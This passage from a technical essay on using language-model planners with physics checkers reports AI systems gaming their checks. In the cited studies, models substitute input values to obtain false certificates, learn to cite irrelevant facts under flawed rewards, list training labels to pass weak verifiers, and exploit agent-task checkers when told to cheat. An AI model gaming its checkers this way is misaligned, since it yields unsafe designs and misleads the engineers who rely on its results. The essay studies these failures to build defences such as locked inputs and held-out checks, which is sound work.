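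A further remedy is to let the checker decline to give a verdict. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes designs and a physics program returns "certified", "impossible" or, for requests outside what it can judge, "unknown". On 50 feasible tasks in five fields, from drone rotors to drug particles, the model alone produced valid designs for 26, and the full system certified 44. The system gave no certificate for the other six, so it missed some feasible designs, but it made no false accepts as judged by the program's own equations.

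Vyas and Stoev write that a certificate is about "the engine's equations, not about physical reality in full". They give the example of a drug formulation that satisfies the theory but fails in the laboratory because of forces the theory omits.

An "unknown" verdict on the floor beam would be useful if the checker has a buckling test but nobody has entered whether a slab holds the top flange. The software can then prompt the user for the missing fact instead of assuming a slab. But if the programmers never thought of buckling, the checker has no field to flag as empty, so it returns "certified".

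Some gaps therefore remain until somebody compares the model with the object, and a poorly chosen measurement can still miss them. Suppose an engineer puts half the load on the finished IPE 270 and measures how far it sags. A sag of about 10 mm confirms that the ends are free to rotate, since rigid ends would allow only 2 mm. But the moment at that load is about 34 kNm, well below the 56 kNm at which buckling becomes a danger, so the beam would pass this test with or without its slab.

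## Does a planner learn to exploit its checker?

The harm from a gap in the checker depends on how often the planner's designs contain errors that the gap lets through. If the planner's proposals are unrelated to the checker's weak points, the harm is proportional to the size of the gap.

### A pass means less on a hard task

Suppose a share g of the planner's proposals is good. The checker accepts all of these, but also accepts a share a of the bad ones. The bad share of the accepted designs is then

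(1 − g)a / (g + (1 − g)a).

For a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad designs, the results are:

| Good proposals (g) | Proposals accepted | Bad share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 3% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 6% | 83% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but on a hard task it receives far more bad designs. A firm that tests its checker on ordinary floor beams and then relies on it for an unusual roof will trust it too much. If the task has no solution, g is zero and every accepted design is bad.

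The earlier calculation for PhyCAD assumed a perfect final check, so training the planner only reduced the number of attempts needed to get a good design. With an imperfect check, training also makes a design that passes more likely to be good. If the share of good designs rises from 0.7% to 55.7%, the share of accepted designs that are bad falls from 88% to 4%, provided that a, the share of bad designs that pass the check, stays at 5%.

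The rate at which the checker passes bad designs, a, may not stay at 5%. If a planner submits 20 bad variants of one design, and the checker's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repair loops and optimisers also move towards designs that score better, and a design can score better because it is better or because the checker overrates it.

### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

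Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In topology optimisation, a program divides a block into thousands of small elements and selects which should contain material, usually to make the part as stiff as possible for a given weight. Without precautions, it often fills whole areas with solid and empty squares in a chessboard pattern.

The solid squares touch only at their corners, so a real part would be very weak there. The finite element model overestimates the stiffness because squares that meet at a corner share a point that passes force between them, and the simplest four-cornered elements can't deform in the way that would reveal the weakness. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source optimisation program, describes the pattern as an artefact of this overestimate.

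*Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (2017) explains the effect with a theorem. For a broad class of linear problems,

true compliance = calculated compliance + (numerical error)²,

where compliance measures how much the part gives under its load. The optimiser minimises the calculated compliance. It can do so by making the part stiffer or by choosing a shape for which the numerical error is larger, and the paper calls designs of the latter kind "false minima".

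At Sleipner, engineers chose a bad mesh by accident. In topology optimisation, the mesh may be adequate for almost every shape, but the program searches so many shapes that it finds the few for which the mesh is inadequate.

The obvious test is to recalculate the finished design on a finer mesh. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) did this with a checkerboard design that had scored well on a mesh of 8,192 elements. The score worsened as the mesh became finer, which exposed the fault. But the estimated error hardly changed, even with 256 times as many elements, so the finer meshes still didn't give a reliable value.

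Engineers have two common remedies. They can make the checker more accurate by using better elements, or several elements for each square of material. They can also apply a density filter, which averages each element's density with its neighbours' so that solid and empty squares can't alternate. The filter stops the optimiser from exploiting the checker's error, much as an action mask would, but doesn't correct the error.

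### When the planner supplies the facts

A language model can exploit a checker without a numerical error if it can fill in the checker's inputs itself. Vyas and Stoev, whose "certified", "impossible" and "unknown" verdicts appeared earlier, tested this with requests that have no valid answer.

In one, two orbiting bodies have masses of 36 and 29 suns, and the user asks the system to verify that their chirp mass is 50 suns. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that shapes the gravitational waves they give off:

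M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

The true chirp mass is 28.1 solar masses, so the system should refuse to certify a value of 50. But if the checker takes the masses from the model, the model can submit two bodies of 57.4 solar masses each. Their chirp mass is 50, so the checker issues a correct certificate for the wrong pair. The instruction not to change the masses appears only in the prompt, which the checker doesn't read.

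The same substitution would work on the earlier floor beam. An IPE 240 sags 31 mm over the real span of 6 m and fails. If the planner enters a span of 5 m, the calculated sag is 15 mm against a limit of 20 mm, and the beam passes.

Vyas and Stoev's system, Physics-Anchored Certification, prevents the planner from exploiting its checker by limiting which values the model can write. The software reads the quantities that the request fixes and locks them. The model can write only the free design variables, and the checker calculates everything else, including the quantity under test.

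The authors examined the astronomy requests most closely, because the substitution is easiest there. The table counts false certificates:

| Condition | Model supplies the quantity | Checker derives the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Model always picks its likeliest words | 10 of 15 | not run |
| Model's choices more random | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Deliberate fault in the checking software | 3 of 15 | 0 of 30 |
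| Total | 19 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Vyas and Stoev also gave each of two models 25 impossible requests drawn from all five fields in their study. In total, they ran 80 trials in which the derived check was the only one available, and found no false certificates.

The rate of 19 in 45 trials overstates how common the problem is, because those trials repeat only three requests in the field where the checker is easiest to exploit. Across the five fields, the weaker kind of checker issued two false certificates in 25 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one in 25 with Llama 3.3 70B. The zero results are more convincing because the model cannot write the locked values, so those trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

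Without a checker, Gemini produced passing designs for seven of the 25 impossible requests. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", it still produced passing designs for two, and it also refused four requests that had a solution.

Locking the inputs sometimes makes the model stall without reaching a verdict. Llama certified only 33 of 50 feasible designs, and it often failed because it repeated the checker's correction in prose instead of submitting it. Newer models would probably stall less.

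The guarantee still covers only the checker's equations, and it depends on the software reading the request correctly. If the software locks the span at 5 m by mistake, the planner can't correct the error. Locking inputs also doesn't prevent checkerboards, because the optimiser creates them by changing only the material layout, which it is supposed to change.

### Training against a flawed checker

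If a checker mistakenly accepts a wrong answer during training, the planner can learn to produce more answers like it. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of every answer, which is rarely possible in engineering. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software access rules, which either allow or block an action. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts determine each decision.

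The researchers trained a small language model to explain such decisions by citing the relevant facts. They rewarded its answers using various flawed checkers and scored the same answers in the background with an exact one. Before this training, the model scored 0.73 out of 1 on the exact checker.

| Checker used for training | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.87 |
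| Tests whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Tests whether the deciding facts are among those cited | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Tests only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The checkers in the second and third rows don't penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite more and more of them. In one case it cited eight facts when only three mattered. The training score rose steadily while the explanations got worse. The checker in the last row failed differently. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every answer got full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

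Random errors did less harm. They weakened the training signal but gave the model no consistent fault to learn. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will go. Before training began, Arunkumar and colleagues measured whether the checker tended to score answers too high and how often it ranked the worse of two answers higher. These measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. In repeat runs, the "enough to settle the decision" checker did damage in all ten comparisons, though the amount varied and the damage was statistically clear in only seven.

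Access rules are very different from steel beams, but an engineering checker with a coverage gap also consistently overrates designs with flaws it doesn't check. The earlier brick and machining systems show the same pattern. STABLE filled shapes with tiny bricks when nothing rewarded connecting them, and MillBill's language model deleted a deburring step that its simulation couldn't detect. An engineer could copy the audit by preparing pairs of designs of known quality and counting how often the checker ranks the worse one higher, though this would find only the gaps that the pairs cover.

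Large commercial models have also learned to exploit checkers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models labelled examples and asked for the general rule behind the labels. The checker tested only whether the answer reproduced the labels, so a model could pass by listing them. Models from the GPT-5 family, which were trained with automatically checked rewards, sometimes did this, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which lacked such training, never did.

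The shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also increased with reasoning effort, from none at GPT-5-mini's low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Both parts of the earlier formula therefore get worse on hard tasks, because good proposals become rarer and bad ones are more likely to pass.

Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcuts with a second check that renamed the objects in each task, so that a real rule still worked but a list of the old names failed. When they trained two copies of a model, the one rewarded for passing the weak check took more and more shortcuts, while the one rewarded for passing the renaming check took almost none.

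A sound engineering design should still pass its checks after similar changes. For example, rotating a part relative to the grid of its finite element model doesn't change its real strength, so a large change in the calculated stress suggests that the design depends on the grid.

### Repairing checkers

Checkers can be made harder to exploit, although the results so far are partial. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without showing them the checkers' code. At least one model succeeded on 409 of the tasks (22%).

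The researchers then moved each checker to a separate workspace that received only the files it needed. An AI model then alternated between searching for a way to pass without doing the task and repairing the checker. After each repair, the checker still had to accept honest solutions, because otherwise a repair could block exploits by rejecting everything.

They tested the repairs on 102 tasks, using stronger models than the one that had made them. The table gives the share of attempts at cheating that succeeded:

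| Attacking model | Code hidden, before repair | Code hidden, after | Code visible, before repair | Code visible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points. The models had instructions to cheat, so these figures show what is possible, not how often models cheat in normal work.

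The last column is probably the more relevant one for engineering, because design standards are public, many solvers are open source, and a repair loop shows the planner exactly which limits it has broken. But a beam checker that reads one geometry file has fewer weaknesses to exploit than a test of a whole computer system. In either case, it is easy to copy the separate workspace, where the planner hands over its design and has no access to the checker's software, limits or results file.

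### Designs at the limit on every check

Optimisation can also make designs more fragile without exploiting any error, because it removes spare strength that no rule requires. Ordinary buildings have a lot of it. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, analysed over 10,000 beams from 23 British building designs and found an average utilisation of 0.40. The main reason was labour cost, which builders reduce by using only a few beam sizes, so most beams are larger than they need to be.

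Caution also seems to be a factor. *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames* found that 36% of the steel in its sample was unused, mostly because engineers appeared reluctant to design beams above a utilisation of 0.8.

The extra steel in Moynihan and Allwood's buildings absorbs mistakes that the design code doesn't cover. They consider it surplus that adds nothing to safety, which is right only as far as the code goes. If a model wrongly treats a beam's free ends as rigid, the true bending moment is 1.5 times the calculated one. A beam with a calculated utilisation of 0.40 is then really at 0.60, which is still safe, but a beam calculated at 1.00 is really at 1.50. An optimiser that saves steel pushes every beam towards 1.00. The falling safety factor in Luo and colleagues' structural framework was a step in that direction.

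*Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) found that an optimised satellite design had failure probabilities near 50% at the limits it had just reached, which included no safety factor. This is expected, because a value exactly on a limit is as likely to end up above it as below. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a margin of one standard deviation cuts the probability to 16%, two cut it to 2.3% and three to 0.1%. In the study, such margins brought the reliability close to 100% with a slight loss of performance.

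A beam at a utilisation of 1.00 under the Eurocodes is much safer than that, because the factors on load and strength are already in the calculation. But the factors apply to each member separately. If one beam in a building is at its limit, with a failure probability of 1 in 14,000, and the others have plenty of reserve, the building's risk is about the same as that beam's. If ten beams are at their limits and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,400. (The real figure would be lower if all ten depend on the same uncertain load.)

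Buckling is a further danger. Bushnell (1981) explains it in *Buckling of Shells* using a column made of two thin flanges joined by webs. The whole column can bow sideways, or the flanges can crinkle locally. Designers once assumed that a column was most efficient when both happened at the same load, because extra resistance to either would be wasted.

That is true only of a perfect column. Once the flanges crinkle, they keep only about 41% of their stiffness, so the column bows at a much lower load. Real flanges are always slightly wavy and begin to lose stiffness early. The column is most sensitive to this waviness when the two buckling loads are equal, which is the supposed optimum. Bushnell concludes that a fairly well-made column should be designed to bow at a slightly lower load than the one that crinkles its flanges.

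A checker with a separate test for each kind of buckling would give the supposed optimum a utilisation of 1.00 on both and accept it. Both tests are correct, but they don't account for how one kind of buckling triggers the other.

Experiments confirm the effect. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) loaded five aluminium panels until they collapsed. The panels were designed by an optimisation program based on simple buckling theory. All five failed when different kinds of buckling interacted, and the researchers warn of a "violently unstable and unpredictable form of failure".

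Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) report in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* that optimised structures tend to have slender members that reach their critical loads together, and that limiting the buckling load doesn't control how sensitive the structure is to imperfections. They add limits on the structure's behaviour just after buckling, so that its load capacity doesn't suddenly drop. This made their trusses and frames less sensitive to imperfections, but they describe the method as computationally difficult.

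All these designs came from conventional optimisers, which can adjust thousands of variables at once. A language model that tries ten beam sizes has far fewer chances to exploit an error in the checker. The difference shrinks when the model runs an optimiser itself, or trains on tens of thousands of designs with a reward for low weight.

### How far the defences reach

Locking the inputs is the easiest defence and has few drawbacks. Any checker can read the span, loads, supports and material from a file that the planner can't edit. But the planner still has to choose some quantities, and it can use those to exploit the checker's errors.

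Capping a reward reduces the benefit of an implausibly good score. PhyCAD caps the reward for safety margin for a different purpose, and lighter parts still score better, so the planner is rewarded for approaching every limit. A more protective rule would stop rewarding lower weight once a design reaches, say, a utilisation of 0.9. The added weight can be small. In *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026), an L-shaped beam optimised with a reliability requirement used only about 8% more material than one optimised without it, and the lighter beam was about 13 times as likely to fail. However, a 10% margin won't make up for a missing buckling test.

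A held-out checker is a checker the planner never searches or trains against. It can use a different solver, a different mesh or a more complete theory. In the hard task at the start of this section, 31% of the accepted designs were bad. If a second checker accepts only 10% of those, the share of bad designs falls to about 4%. If the second checker shares most of the first one's assumptions and accepts 80% of them, the share falls only to 26%.

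The second checker also becomes less useful if the planner receives its report and tries again, because the planner is then searching for a design that passes both checkers. When a design fails at this stage, firms should therefore find out what the first checker missed, rather than just using the failure as feedback for another attempt.

When a second calculation disagrees with the optimiser's, someone also has to work out why. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) optimised shapes on a fixed grid, then recalculated their stresses on a separate mesh fitted to their outlines. For an L-shaped beam, the two peak stresses differed more after the optimiser had largely removed the main stress concentration. The paper attributes this to small differences between the optimised shape and its reconstruction, so the gap was not evidence of an exploited error.

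The most independent checks are usually the least convenient. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that verdicts that take less time and fewer resources give less information about the task. Design offices already use a similar range of checks, from a formula that takes a millisecond to a prototype on a test rig. A planner can use the formula thousands of times, and a company that makes brackets can also load a few finished ones until they break, as Butler and colleagues did with their panels. For a one-off building, the held-out check usually has to be another calculation.
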